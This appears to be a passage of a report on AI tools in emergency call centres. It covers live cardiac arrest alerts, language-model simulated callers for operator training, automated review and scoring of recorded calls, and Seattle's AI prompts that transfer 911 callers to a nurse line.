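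The nurses also saw benefits in decision support, which could prompt them to reassess a patient. One admitted that it would be easy to meet a young man with a slight fever and a fast pulse, decide that he was basically fine, and then notice only what confirmed this.

### What a prompt could add or displace

A model checks every call it processes, including those where the operator is wrong but feels sure and so would not ask a colleague. If nothing seemed amiss to the operator in many of Oslo's missed stroke calls, having more colleagues available would not have helped, but a prompt from a model might have. The model would also be available when colleagues were busy.

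A colleague can help in ways that a prompt usually can't. In Wales, the colleague often had information that a model working only from the call would lack, such as when a team would be free or what a crew could do. A colleague who overhears part of the call may also question a remark, such as "he's breathing", that the operator has accepted and the model has processed as fact.

One risk is that an unsure operator takes the absence of an alert as a second opinion and doesn't ask the physician. A prompt on one person's screen could also replace a question to a colleague, who would then no longer learn about the patient by overhearing. The planned Welsh score might avoid this, because it would appear on a list that the operator and colleague both already use.

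These are predictions, since no published study appears to have directly observed operators taking calls with live AI alerts. None of the 18 studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed did so. Two examined a cardiac arrest model after a centre had introduced it, but they measured the model's accuracy and errors, not what operators did with its alerts. The review excluded conference papers and preprints, where researchers who study how people use computers often publish, so it could have missed some fieldwork.

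A pilot run on live calls may not test how operators use the software. EENA's *Detecting out-of-hospital cardiac arrest using artificial intelligence* describes a project in France and Italy in 2018 and 2019 in which Corti's software listened to calls in real time. The report, which Corti staff helped to write, states that undetected arrests in France fell by 5.5 percentage points with the software's support. But the evaluation it describes ran the model on 232 recorded calls, 117 of them arrests, and compared the results with what the call-takers had recognised. This shows what the model could detect in a sample where half the patients were in arrest, but not whether any call-taker acted on an alert.

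The recordings from the Copenhagen trial could provide some of the missing evidence. If the alerts prompted operators to check for cardiac arrest, operators should have asked about breathing more often in the seconds after a visible alert than after a hidden one. Calls with false alerts could also show whether operators kept asking about cardiac arrest when the caller was describing something else. Recordings would not capture a glance at a colleague or a question asked off the line, so researchers would still need to observe operators in the room.

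## Training operators with simulated callers and for work with AI

Emergency dispatch centres can use AI to play the caller in practice calls, and they have to teach operators to work with AI tools on real calls. Practice with simulated callers is further along. Nashville's 911 centre has run more than a thousand sessions, whereas American training guidelines from June 2026 list AI as a topic without giving any detail.

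### What role-play costs

New operators usually practise with colleagues. In Nashville, one experienced staff member plays the caller while another instructs the trainee. Chen, Chason and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Sim911* that this takes 84 staff hours for a typical class of 12 trainees, each taking 60 practice calls averaging three and a half minutes. Trainees encountered only 48% of the incident types in their first three days. Four of the 33 practice scenarios the researchers reviewed involved vulnerable callers, such as people with limited English.

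The range of callers mattered more than the range of incidents. Chen and Ma (2026), in *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI*, recall that the centre first asked for "more realistic" scenarios, which the researchers took to mean more types of emergency. They discovered the misunderstanding only when staff tried a prototype. A calm native speaker reporting a heart attack gives a trainee different practice from a panicking caller who speaks little English.

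### How to build a simulated caller

Sim911 uses a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to play the caller. It prepares and runs a call in five steps:

1. **Scenario.** The trainer chooses one of 57 incident types and can add circumstances, such as severe weather, or a special request.
2. **Persona.** The trainer also sets the caller's age and emotional state, and can make the caller homeless, for example, or a non-native speaker.
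3. **Facts.** The software retrieves past Nashville calls with matching labels, along with real local addresses, a map and the centre's protocols.
4. **Instructions.** The model receives a step-by-step explanation of the scenario and examples of how similar callers spoke.
5. **Checks.** Other software tests each reply before the trainee hears it. It rejects replies that have the wrong format, don't fit the chosen incident or give an address that does not exist.

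After a rejection, the model tries again, up to a limit of three attempts. The checks caught 98% of poor replies with that limit, compared with 53% with a limit of one. Trainees and trainers can also reject replies.

The labels leave many details for the model to invent. In one session, a trainee wrongly said the caller had described an abandoned car as red. The simulated caller replied that it had not mentioned a colour and that the car was grey. This is good practice in not assuming things, but medical calls need tighter control, because the correct response would change if the model changed its account of the patient's breathing halfway through.

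*DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) bases its simulated calls on patient profiles from MIMIC-III, a dataset of hospital records. A language model turns each profile into a short background story and chooses a suitable caller from six types, including the patient, a bystander, a relative and someone who may have caused the emergency. Rules exclude impossible choices, such as an unconscious patient making the call. The simulated caller works from the story, which describes visible symptoms, so it is less likely to sound like a medical chart. Five real 911 transcripts provide examples of how callers talk.

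In DispatchMAS, AI also plays the dispatcher. After each turn, a classifier assigns the call to one of 32 complaints, or to "Lack of Information", and the software gives the dispatcher model the matching protocol. This setup can test a protocol on many calls without staff. For training, a human would have to play the dispatcher.

Hospital records are a skewed source for simulated emergency calls. They leave out people who died before reaching hospital. They also leave out callers who needed only advice, so a trainee would get little practice in deciding that someone does not need an ambulance.

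### Who judged the simulations?

| | Sim911 | DispatchMAS |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Six training officers, two working operators and two trainees | Four physicians |
| What they judged | The system in general, in a survey | 100 simulated calls, 20 of which all four rated |
| Scores | Realism 4.50 out of 5, authenticity 4.70, helpfulness 4.89 | Dispatcher gave advice in 91% of calls, contacted the right other services in 94%, and told the caller to ring back if necessary in 97% |
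| Comparison with human-led training | Nine of the ten judged it as good or better | None |
| Trainees' later performance on real calls | No data | No data |

Sim911's scores are less impressive than they look. The survey's five-point scale labelled 2 as "neutral", which left three favourable answers and only one unfavourable. Most respondents were training officers, whose work the system reduces, and only two were trainees. The researchers also report that 98% of replies fitted the chosen scenario, but they measured this with the same software that had filtered the replies.

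Physicians rated DispatchMAS on seven questions about the dispatcher's side of the exchange, such as whether the dispatcher's questions were relevant and the advice helpful. They were not asked whether the simulated callers were realistic, so their ratings are little evidence on that point. Software classified 31% of the callers' language as fearful and 25% as sad, but this does not show whether the callers were misleading in the way real ones are, for example about a patient's breathing. Li and colleagues conclude that their findings support using the system for training, but they still need to test it with professional dispatchers.

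Nashville has the most experience of using simulated callers in practice. Over six months, 190 people completed 1,120 sessions with a later version of the simulator, which also scores trainees against the centre's protocol. When trainees reported errors in the system, quality reviewers checked the recordings and found that in 28% of the reports the mistake was the trainee's own. One trainee, for example, had asked for an address but moved on without confirming it. Chen and Ma emphasise these mistaken reports, but most of the reports seem to have been justified.

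Software can also choose which practice call a trainee should take next. *PACE* (Chen, Zhang and Ma, 2026), a system developed with the Nashville centre, tracks 1,053 separate skills and estimates how quickly each trainee learns and forgets. In tests where language models also played the trainees, fast learners first handled a call competently after an average of 22 sessions, compared with 28 under the best competing method. The researchers had set these trainees' learning and forgetting rates using the same two parameters that PACE estimates, which probably favoured PACE.

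In a further test on 923 real training records, PACE agreed with the training officers' choice of what to practise next in 95% of cases. This suggests that PACE could save the officers time, but the test cannot show that it would choose better than they do, because success was measured by agreement with them.

CISA tells centres that simulations can improve operators' skills. That is plausible, but none of these studies tested how trainees later handled real calls. Chen and Ma acknowledge this and suggest tracking certification, staff retention and the quality of live calls.

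### A conventional course tested on real calls

A pilot study in Tønsberg, Norway, shows that such a test is feasible. In 2019, eight of the emergency medical centre's roughly 30 operators took a course in communicating with callers. It combined three days of group teaching with individual work on recorded calls and continued until the teachers thought the operators could use the skills without help.

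An analyst then compared 32 randomly selected real calls, half from before the course and half from about two months after it. The operators had started using the recommended greeting, and they more often acknowledged callers' help and responded to their emotions. Their use of open questions did not increase and stayed at about half of all the questions they asked.

The trained operators became faster, although the researchers had worried that the new habits would slow them down. Across 3,034 calls, their average time to log a first decision fell from 169 to 141 seconds. In a comparison group of eight operators, it fell from 193 to 178 seconds, so the trained group improved by 13 seconds more.

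This evidence is modest. The centre had picked the applicants who scored highest in an interview about competence and motivation, so other operators might gain less. The analyst did not know which calls came from after the course, but could probably guess, because only those calls included the new greeting. The study also did not check whether the decisions were right, so it cannot show whether the faster decisions were an improvement. Still, it found changes in ordinary work two months later, which no study of the AI simulators has shown.

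A centre could run a stronger test by randomly assigning new operators to train with either simulated callers or human role-players, then comparing how they handle live calls in their first months. It would need to measure something that comes up often, such as whether they confirmed the address, because at Copenhagen's rate an operator who takes 1,000 calls a year handles only about seven cardiac arrests.

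### What operators learn about AI tools

Operators who work with AI alerts need to know how often the alerts are right, when to override them, what to record and how to work without the tool. The Copenhagen researchers regretted not teaching their operators more. American training requirements have barely begun to cover these skills.

The National 911 Program's *Recommended Minimum Guidelines for Initial Public Safety Telecommunicator Training* (2026) have the backing of APCO, NENA and the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch, which maintain widely used dispatch protocols. The voluntary guidelines list "Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)" under both technology and call processing, and "Identifying Technology Failures and/or Disruptions" as a separate topic. They give no further detail, so a centre could cover AI with a short talk or a full course on reading and overriding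 alerts.

The guidelines' list of continuing education topics does not include AI, although "Technology Updates" could cover it. The omission is odd because a centre that installs a new tool has to train existing staff as well as recruits. The guidelines also require compliance with approved protocols, but have no rule for when an AI recommendation conflicts with the protocol.

Pennsylvania's binding *911 Training, Certification, and Quality Assurance/Quality Improvement Requirements* (2026), issued by the state's emergency management agency (PEMA), define AI as a system designed to support staff and "improve speed, accuracy, and efficiency". The lists of required topics for trainees and call-takers do not name AI, but they do include backup procedures and equipment training "with practical demonstration of skill". A centre could reasonably count an AI alert as equipment and require operators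 to show that they can handle a false alarm and an outage, but neither list specifically requires this.

The Pennsylvania rules still base the entry-level course on APCO's 2015 training standard. APCO (2025) approved a revised version in October 2025, and its announcement mentions "emerging technologies" but not AI. The same month, it started work on a separate standard for using AI in emergency centres, which is meant to cover training. By September 2026, APCO International had set up a working group, but its AI news listed no finished standard.

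Guidance for ambulance crews is more explicit about responsibility. *Artificial Intelligence Use In EMS* (2025), from NASEMSO, the association of state emergency medical officials, advises that an AI error never relieves a clinician of responsibility. It recommends that agencies write their own AI policies and consider closely monitored pilots before wider use. A call centre that adopted the same rule without teaching operators when to override the tool would hold them responsible for errors they had little chance of catching.

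An operator giving CPR instructions cannot stop to write a paragraph explaining why they overrode an alert. Pressing a button, such as "patient is talking" or "already treating as cardiac arrest", would take only a second or two. The centre could then see how many alerts operators heeded and why they set the others aside.

### Could operators lose the skill?

If a tool picks out the important cue, new operators may never learn to notice it themselves. For example, if a "Suspect cardiac arrest" alert appears whenever a caller says that an unconscious patient is snoring, a recruit might learn to wait for the alert instead of listening for mentions of snoring. But the recruit could instead learn from the alert that snoring can be a sign of cardiac arrest, which is more likely if the software shows what triggered it.

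Losing skill at recognising cardiac arrests might not matter much for recognition while the tool is working. The Copenhagen model detected more of the 2014 arrests than operators did, so operators with no such skill who followed every alert would have found more than the real operators did.

Operators who relied on the tool would miss more cardiac arrests when it was down. During the Copenhagen trial, the model failed to process a quarter of calls. At that rate, it could not have raised an alert for about 230 of the 918 arrests in the 2014 recordings. Each ten-point fall in the percentage of arrests that operators recognise unaided would then mean about 23 more missed arrests a year. If the tool were down for only 1% of calls, the same fall would mean about one more missed arrest a year.

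Operators also need to be able to tell true alerts from false ones. An operator without this skill could only guess or follow every alert, which would send many ambulances out on false alerts.

The closest evidence from dispatch is the Swedish trial of risk scores, in which dispatchers' decisions without the scores got neither better nor worse over nearly four years. That is mildly reassuring, but the confidence interval includes a 2% monthly fall in the odds of a correct decision, which would cut the odds by about 60% over the trial. The software also hid the scores in nearly half of the comparisons, so dispatchers kept practising without them. They would not get that practice in a centre that always showed the scores.

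Neither randomised trial tested whether people who start the job with an AI tool can manage without it. The planned Canadian trial could provide some evidence, because it alternates periods with and without the alerts. In the later periods without alerts, operators should recognise fewer arrests than they did before the trial if they have come to depend on the alerts, and more if the alerts have taught them what to listen for.

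Skills that people rarely use also fade. PACE assumes that a trainee's mastery of a skill falls according to this formula:

mastery after a gap = mastery before it × (1 + κt)^(−ψ)

Here t is the time since the trainee last practised, κ sets the timescale and ψ is the trainee's forgetting rate. When κt is 1, mastery of 90% falls to 81% for the slowest forgetters in the PACE simulations (ψ = 0.15) and to 66% for the fastest (ψ = 0.45). Chen and colleagues chose these rates for simulated trainees and did not measure how quickly real operators forget. But seven cardiac arrests a year give an operator little practice, and an alert that arrives before the operator has worked out the problem would reduce that practice further.

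Simulated callers could make up for some of this. Operators could take a few practice calls each month with the alert switched off, and others in which it was wrong or failed to appear when the simulated patient was in cardiac arrest. This would let them practise overriding the tool and working without it, at no risk to patients. Chen and Ma list appropriate reliance on AI among the skills training should develop, but the Nashville sessions they describe cover ordinary call-taking, without simulated alerts.

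## AI review of recorded calls and the supervision of operators

Nashville's simulator scores trainees with a method that the centre has also tried on recordings of real 911 calls. Such software could let a centre check all of an operator's calls instead of a small sample. In Nashville, the method's marks matched those of human reviewers fairly closely. There is little evidence yet that it makes operators better at their jobs. If a centre's checklist penalises good judgement, checking every call would make that problem worse.

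### Quality review by hand

In American centres, a supervisor traditionally reviews the recordings and notes from a random sample of each operator's calls, according to Domestic Preparedness. The supervisor scores each call against a checklist, with items such as whether the operator confirmed the address and asked about breathing.

The *Dispatch Audit Policy & Procedure* (2024) of England's South East Coast Ambulance Service (SECAmb) requires auditors to listen in live for 90 minutes, usually without warning, as dispatchers send ambulances. A dispatcher fails by scoring below 86%, missing a compulsory item, or doing something so unsafe that the auditor has to step in. Being able to step in is an advantage of live listening over any review of recordings.

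Dispatchers with known quality problems should have three audits a month, those on probation two, and everyone else one every two months. Each audit lasts 90 minutes, so dispatchers in the last group are observed for nine hours a year, or about half a per cent of a full-time job. If a situation does not come up during an audit, the dispatcher gets full marks for handling it, so a quiet spell can produce a high score.

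The policy also protects dispatchers, and it warns managers that "fear and anxiety block learning". Auditors must work at least one dispatch shift a month and regularly compare their marking with one another's. They explain results face to face, and a dispatcher who disagrees has 14 days to appeal through a line manager. A second failure within three months brings in the human resources department.

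Small samples seldom include the calls that matter most. American standards call for reviewing at least 2% of calls, according to *Long Beach to use new AI program to review 911 dispatch calls* (Buono, 2026). If an operator handles seven cardiac arrests a year, a random 2% sample has about a 13% chance of including any of them.

### How software reviews a call

Chen, An and colleagues (2025), in *LogiDebrief*, describe the Nashville system in the most detail. With the centre's quality reviewers, they broke its manuals down into 2,215 requirements, each with the conditions under which it applies. For example, operators should tell a caller to raise a bitten limb unless the animal was a snake. The software then works through each call:

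1. **Transcription.** The system works from a transcript that separates the operator's words from the caller's.
2. **Context.** A language model decides whether the call needed police, fire or medical help, which of 57 call types it belonged to, and whether it involved any of six critical situations, such as childbirth or CPR.
3. **Selection.** The software drops every requirement whose conditions did not arise.
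4. **Checking.** The model answers a narrow yes-or-no question about each remaining requirement, such as whether the operator asked for the address. Logical rules check the timing, for instance whether the question came in the first few turns. A map service checks that the address exists.
5. **Scoring.** The software combines the answers into the centre's usual form, marking each item "Yes", "No", "Refused" (by the caller) or "NA".
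6. **Feedback.** A template tells the operator which requirement they missed. If the model's stated confidence in an answer is below 70%, the answer goes to a human reviewer.

The narrow questions matter because language models can become less accurate when they get everything at once. When the researchers gave a small model the transcript, the rules and some examples together, its success rate fell from about 78% to 42% as the text grew longer. *INSURE-Dial* (2026), a study of calls to health insurers, found that models judged compliance reliably when they were told which part of the call to examine, but much less reliably when they had to find it themselves. *Prompt-and-Check* (2025), which tests small models on communication checklists in simulation training, also extracts the relevant passages before asking about each item.

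Someone still has to decide what counts as a failure. Under the published Nashville rules, an operator fails the address check if they do not confirm the address again before the call ends. If the caller refuses to give an address, the check should be marked "Refused". Such a call meets both conditions, because the operator has no address to confirm, and the rules do not state which mark takes priority.

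### What the Nashville results show

Chen and colleagues compared the software's marks with those of human reviewers on 1,244 real calls. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of each mark's true cases that the software found with the share of times it was right to give that mark. Using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the system scored 96% on the three checks that apply to every call and 94% on those that depend on the situation. The best methods without the logical rules scored between 88% and 90%.

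The system also scored 94% when a form counted as correct only if every mark on it was right, which is harder to understand. If errors were scattered at random, a form with ten marks, each 95% likely to be correct, would be entirely correct only 60% of the time. The other methods' scores do drop steeply, to 64% or less, and the same system running on the small model Llama 3.2 drops to 59%. The GPT-4o version could avoid such a drop only if nearly all its errors fell in the same few calls. That could happen if it misidentified the type of call and then applied the wrong checklist, but the article gives no explanation.

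Chen and Ma later reported 94.3% to 95.9% "agreement with expert assessments", which appear to be the same F1 scores. Neither version reports how often the software is right when it marks a step as missed, the figure most useful to a supervisor. Professional operators seldom miss steps, as Chen and colleagues point out, so most of the software's judgements on real calls are easy.

The researchers simulated 13,200 calls to get more examples of operator mistakes, using a scripted operator who knew only 25%, 50% or 75% of the requirements. The system did about as well on these, which is encouraging. But language models generated the calls, which probably had little of the shouting, poor sound and overlapping speech that make real recordings hard to transcribe.

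Human reviewers also make mistakes. The software sometimes flagged missed steps that reviewers had overlooked, and the comparison would count these flags as software errors. People also apply the same checklist differently, so the auditors at SECAmb compare their marking. Knowing how often two Nashville reviewers agreed would show whether 94% is close to the best any reviewer could achieve.

The software saved much less time than Chen and colleagues report. Manual review took 11.5 minutes a call, and the software took less than 30 seconds. The reported saving of 311.85 hours equals 11 minutes for each of the 1,701 calls the software helped review. But people also reviewed 1,244 of those calls, so the centre saved time only on the other 457, which comes to about 84 hours. Only those 457 calls increased coverage. They would raise the share of calls reviewed in a month from 3.3% to about 4%,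 although the software could clearly have handled many more.

Estimates of savings also depend on how long manual review takes, and the figures vary widely. A co-founder of GovWorx, which sells review software, told WXYZ that a person needs 77 minutes to review a seven-minute call, nearly seven times the Nashville average.

In a blind comparison with 27 participants, 25 preferred the software's feedback to a human reviewer's. They rated it 4.33 out of 5 for covering the key steps, against 2.37 for the human feedback. Most participants were trainees, and the comparison did not test whether the feedback helped them handle later calls better.

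### Seattle and Boston

Seattle's fire department first used Corti's AI only to check completed calls and later added live prompts about its nurse line, according to EMS1. The department's assistant chief said staff could review only a small percentage of medical calls, while the AI could quickly check many more to make sure operators were asking the right questions.

Corti's *Seattle Fire Dept Triaging Accuracy* (2024) reports that the department previously reviewed 0.25% of its 149,000 calls a year, or about one a day. It typically chose calls that someone had complained about. Complaints are a poor way to find triage mistakes, since a family may never learn that an operator could have recognised a cardiac arrest sooner.

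In *Webinar*, Cullen describes how the department used the software. A manual review took 30 to 40 minutes, much of it spent pausing the recording and copying times into a spreadsheet. The software could show when operators asked a given question across all calls and calculate figures such as the median time to learn whether the patient was conscious. Managers could then change the wording or order of the questions and see whether the time fell, but reviewers still had to listen to recordings.

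This treats slow questioning as a possible fault in the protocol as well as in the operator. The webinar argued that concentrating on the weakest performers does little for the centre as a whole. Corti reports that changing the order and phrasing of questions helped operators identify key information sooner, with a 13% reduction in time for stroke calls. It does not say how it measured this, and the protocol changed at the same time as the software, so the figure is weak evidence for AI review itself.

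In Boston, the AI flags parts of calls that went especially well or badly, and people review those. Corti's *Boston EMS* states that the old review process risked creating a punitive culture, because reviewers saw few calls and looked mainly for mistakes. This is plausible, but Corti sells the AI and gives no figures to support the criticism.

### From 2% of calls to all of them

Suppose a centre takes 100,000 calls a year and moves from reviewing 2% of them to reviewing all of them with software that marks 5% of calls wrongly. If each call received a single pass or fail, the software would make 5,000 errors a year, compared with 100 if it reviewed only the 2% sample.

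A reviewer marks many actions on a real form. The table assumes 16 per call, because Chen and Ma put the average number of required actions in Nashville's protocols at 15.6. It also assumes that operators miss 4% of these actions and that the software's error rate is the same for completed and missed actions.

| | 2% of calls | All calls |
|---|---|---|
| Calls reviewed | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Steps marked | 32,000 | 1,600,000 |
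| Wrong marks | 1,600 | 80,000 |
| Missed steps correctly flagged | 1,216 | 60,800 |
| Completed steps wrongly flagged as missed | 1,536 | 76,800 |

More than half of the flags would be false because missed steps are uncommon. Most cardiac arrest alerts are false for the same reason. Full review would still find 60,800 missed steps, while a human reviewing the 2% sample could find at most 1,280.

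Supervisors could not check all the flags and would have to choose among them. At one minute each, the 137,600 flags would take about 2,300 hours, six times as long as reviewing 2,000 calls by hand at Nashville's pace. Supervisors could, for example, check every flag for a missed breathing question and ignore most of those for a missed phone number.

If the errors were scattered at random, 56% of calls would have at least one wrong mark. If they were concentrated in a few calls, as the Nashville results imply, most operators would usually see correct reports and occasionally one that was almost entirely wrong, which would be easier to spot and dispute than scattered errors.

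Random errors matter less in an operator's average over a year, but they still lower it. With this software, an operator who completed 96% of steps would score 91.4%, and one who completed 90% would score 86%, which is SECAmb's pass mark. A centre that kept its old pass mark after switching to software could therefore fail operators whose work had not changed.

Consistent errors are worse than random ones because reviewing more calls does not average them out. If the software transcribes one operator's accent badly, that operator will score lower on every shift.

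### What supervisors do instead

Long Beach, California, receives about 600,000 emergency calls a year. Its supervisors aimed to check 12,000 of them but fell short, according to Long Beach Post (2026). In February 2026 the city was testing CommsCoach, GovWorx's review software, which scores every call and flags those with problems such as an improper tone, an argument or a missing follow-up question. Supervisors then review the flagged calls and coach the operators.

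Handling exceptions in this way reduces the number of calls supervisors review only if the software flags few of them. If it flags more than 2%, they have more calls to review than the 12,000 they could not manage before, though checking one flagged moment should be quicker than scoring a whole call. They would also need to sample unflagged calls to find mistakes the software missed.

Saving staff time is part of the appeal. Jannene reports that Milwaukee pays $64,000 a year for GovWorx's system, a price its director compared with the cost of hiring 8 to 13 more people to do the same work. Trainers and some operators there first spent several weeks adapting the system to how the city handles calls.

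AI review replaces operators' occasional coaching with continuous measurement. Nashville's operators handle more than 80 calls a day and used to get feedback at the end of a shift, when they could hardly remember individual callers. Prompt feedback should be easier to learn from, and software applies the same rules at any hour. Long Beach also plans to let supervisors follow an evaluation with a simulated call on the skill the operator needs to practise.

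But 80 reports a day is more than anyone could use, and a list of failures can discourage people. Chen and Ma changed the feedback on Nashville's simulator to include what trainees had done well. Users facing the hardest scenarios then completed 89% of their sessions, up from 76%. This was a before-and-after comparison in training, so it only suggests what might help on real calls.

### When the checklist is wrong

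Scoring every call makes the protocol, including its faults, matter more. Kirby, Voss and Benger (2023), in *Identifying patients at imminent risk of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, interviewed 12 people who had worked in emergency call centres at two English ambulance services. They asked about patients who are deteriorating but not yet in cardiac arrest when the call begins. The call-takers have no clinical training and follow a scripted protocol. The protocol's licence requires the centres to audit how closely call-takers follow it.

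The interviewees named compliance auditing as one barrier to recognising these patients. Audit scores could affect whether a call-taker was allowed to work overtime or apply for promotion. As a result, interviewees said, newer staff kept to the script, while experienced staff departed from it when they thought the patient needed something else. One interviewee believed that a call-taker who departed from the script would probably fail the audit but might have saved a life.

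The script also seldom has operators repeat a question once the caller has answered it. An operator who asks about breathing at the start and never again can get full marks while the patient gets worse. Software that checks only whether the operator asked the question would repeat this scoring mistake on every call.

Some interviewees relied on the protocol because they lacked clinical training, and an audit could reassure a call-taker that they had done everything right. The study is small and cannot show how often auditing caused call-takers to miss a dying patient. The researchers also sent participants a link to a short film about their earlier work before the interviews, which may have influenced some answers. Other evidence favours strictness, as recognition of cardiac arrests rose after the Danish training programme taught operators to follow their protocol closely. A script may work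 well for patients already in cardiac arrest but badly for those about to go into it.

Automated review would sharply increase the pressure on operators to follow the script. When reviewers score only 2% of calls, they miss most departures from it. If software scores every call, the expected penalty for a departure is 50 times as large, unless the centre changes its rules. As in the threshold calculation, a larger penalty can push operators towards a choice that is worse for the patient.

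The academy behind the protocol worries instead that AI review will be too lenient. IAED Journal's *AI-Based Quality Assurance* argues that software might check only whether an operator asked about chest pain, and so accept a leading question such as "S/he doesn't have chest pain, does s/he?" This is a fair criticism of simple checks, but software could also compare the operator's wording with the script. Exact wording is hard even for experts, as the article shows when it gives "Does s/he have any chest pain?" as the correct question and then criticises the word "any". The academy also has a commercial interest, since it is developing its own review product and says that competitors have no right to use its protocols.

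The operators Kirby and colleagues interviewed would gain little from software that enforced the exact wording on every call. One of them suggested that audits should consider whether leaving the script led to a better result for the patient. Reviewing every call could help, because it would find far more departures from the script than a small sample would. The centre could compare these calls with what ambulance crews found, and change the script where operators who left it were usually right. Cullen's summary similarly proposes using flagged deviations to learn how operators get the best results.

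### Scores, unions and discipline

The harm a wrong score can do to an operator depends on how the centre may use it. In Long Beach, each scored call will form part of an employee's overall evaluation, according to Buono. The use policy in the City of Long Beach's *Privacy Evaluation Report Card* prohibits "unauthorized employee monitoring or unsubstantiated disciplinary purposes". That seems to rule out punishing someone for a score alone, but a supervisor who listened to the call and agreed with the score could probably count that as substantiation. Staff can override the software's answers. The city conferred with the dispatchers' union before the contract went to the council.

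San Diego's police department has been more cautious: its dispatchers use an AI service that can track whether they follow protocol, but the department was not using that feature in May 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A police spokesperson said the department would have to consult the union before using it to flag mistakes. The union's general manager said the service's features help dispatchers, but objected to the idea of AI taking over their work.

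A union contract can set firmer limits. The *2025-2026 Agreement* between the City of Bellingham, Washington, and its dispatchers' guild provides for regular random checks and limits how long each review can be kept to one year. Supervisors must store reviews separately from employees' individual files, though those files may include a summary of the findings. If a review reveals misconduct, the city can open a disciplinary investigation, but it needs just cause to discipline anyone. Dispatchers can also be disciplined for refusing to take part in the reviews.

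The Bellingham rules on quality review do not mention AI and are based on a supervisor checking a few calls. The city must normally give the guild 30 days' notice of material changes to working conditions. Replacing random checks with a score for every call would probably count as a material change, so the guild could negotiate over error rates, appeals and pass marks before the first scores appeared.

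## Seattle: prompts that send callers to a nurse line

Seattle's fire department was already using Corti's software to review completed calls when it extended the software to live calls in December 2023. The software listens to every 911 medical call and, if the call seems suitable, prompts the operator to transfer the caller to a nurse line in Texas. The public learned this two and a half years later from Beekman's *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (2026), a Seattle Times investigation. Transfers had risen by 32% after the prompts began, but the department had no figures showing whether callers were better or worse off.

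### The nurse line

The nurse line opened in February 2022 for callers who seem to have minor problems. The nurse may give advice, arrange a video consultation, send an Uber or order an ambulance. The parent company of American Medical Response (AMR), the city's private ambulance contractor, runs the line.

Most transferred callers still get an ambulance. Beekman's *Seattle patient’s 10-hour wait for ambulance raises concerns about 911 triage systems* reports that the nurses ordered more than 4,600 ambulances in 2025. Firehouse's *Seattle 9-1-1 Callers Sometimes Get Uber, Not Ambulance* (2026) reports that operators transferred about 7,400 calls in 2024, and that 14% of these ended with a ride-share car to an emergency room. Although they cover different years, these figures suggest that about six in ten transferred callers get an ambulance and about a quarter get neither an ambulance nor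 a car to hospital. For most callers, a transfer mainly changes who orders the ambulance and how soon it has to arrive.

Before the line opened, AMR was accumulating penalties because its ambulances often missed their one-hour arrival limit. In 2022 the fire department changed the contract to exempt ambulances ordered by nurses from the time limit and from tracking. A new five-year contract, signed in September 2025, kept the exemption. Every transfer the software prompts therefore spares AMR a possible penalty, although AMR does not make the software.

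Pamela Hogan, a 71-year-old retiree, called 911 in 2022, and an operator transferred her to the nurse line. The nurse recommended care within four hours and ordered an ambulance. Hogan waited more than ten hours on a busy night, called 911 back several times, and later died without receiving any care. The wait was acceptable under AMR's contract, and it is unclear whether it caused her death. Her estate sued the city and AMR, and AMR settled in the summer of 2026.

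The prompts did not exist in 2022, so they played no part in Hogan's wait. Some accounts obscure this, including OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, which states that the use of AI contributed to at least one wrongful death lawsuit. The case still shows how badly a transfer can go, whether an operator decides on it alone or after a prompt.

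Spokane exempts ambulances ordered by nurses from strict time limits too, but Beekman describes other cities with stronger safeguards.

| City | Time standards for ambulances ordered by nurses | What happens if something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle | None | The city does not track the wait, and patients who get worse must redial 911 |
| Vancouver, Washington | The city's usual standards | The city tracks the wait and can penalise AMR |
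| Washington, DC | The city's usual standards | The nurse returns the patient to 911, which sends the ambulance |
| Fort Worth, Texas | Kept by the 911 agency when it set up its own nurse line | Repeated calls or an unexpected delay triggered a stronger response, such as a paramedic's visit |

Fort Worth's rule would have applied to Hogan's case because she kept calling back. Seattle has no automatic trigger for an upgrade, so it depends on someone noticing that the patient has called before and is still waiting. One researcher suggested a simpler rule requiring an ambulance to arrive within the time the nurse recommends.

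These arrangements affect how sure an operator should be before following a prompt. A mistaken transfer does more harm if the ambulance the nurse then orders may take ten hours. Because a wrong decision is more harmful in Seattle than in Vancouver, the earlier threshold calculation implies that Seattle's operators should need stronger evidence that a call is suitable, even if the model and the caller are the same.

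### What the operator sees

When the software detects a suitable call, a message pops up on the operator's screen. The fire chief, Harold Scoggins, told the City Council that the prompt depends on the caller's words and on "the pace, the tone, the tenor". If that is accurate, the software uses more of the call than Corti's Copenhagen model, which classified a transcript. Corti trains the Seattle model on the city's own calls and says it is not allowed to use them to train models for other customers.

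The operator can transfer the call or ignore the message. Chris Lombard, an assistant chief, told Beekman that operators face no penalty for ignoring it, which avoids one pressure to defer to the tool. Emily Brice, of the non-profit group Northwest Health Law Advocates, agreed that this mattered and warned that any incentive to agree with the AI could undermine operators' freedom to ignore the message. Waiting callers may create such an incentive even if supervisors don't, because a transfer lets a nurse handle the rest of the conversation.

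At CONFIRE, a dispatch agency in California, software uses a fixed rule rather than AI to suggest the nurse line whenever a call has an eligible protocol code. An operator who wants to send a standard response instead must choose a reason from a list. This makes declining slightly more work than agreeing, so it probably raises compliance a little. But it also lets the agency count the reasons. If Seattle kept a similar log, it could see where operators think the model is wrong.

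As the department describes them, the prompts encourage operators to transfer callers who might otherwise have got an ambulance, but do not warn operators who are about to transfer someone too ill for the nurse line. Hogan's operator would have needed such a warning, if any software could have helped.

Speech-recognition errors also have different effects in the two systems. If the Copenhagen model failed to pick up that a patient had stopped breathing, no alert appeared and the operator handled the call as usual. In Seattle, the rest of a call may sound minor if the model fails to pick up a mention of chest pain, and a prompt may then wrongly advise the operator to send the caller to the nurse line.

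### A 32% rise in transfers

In May 2026 a department spokesperson told Beekman that the prompts had increased calls sent to the nurse line by 32%. The first public figure, 50%, was wrong. It came from a 2024 Corti news release in which the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the company's technology with the increase.

If the 7,400 transfers in 2024 include the whole rise, operators had been making about 5,600 a year before it, so the increase was about 1,800 a year, or five a day. If six in ten of the additional callers still got an ambulance, about 1,100 more patients a year were waiting for one with no time limit on its arrival.

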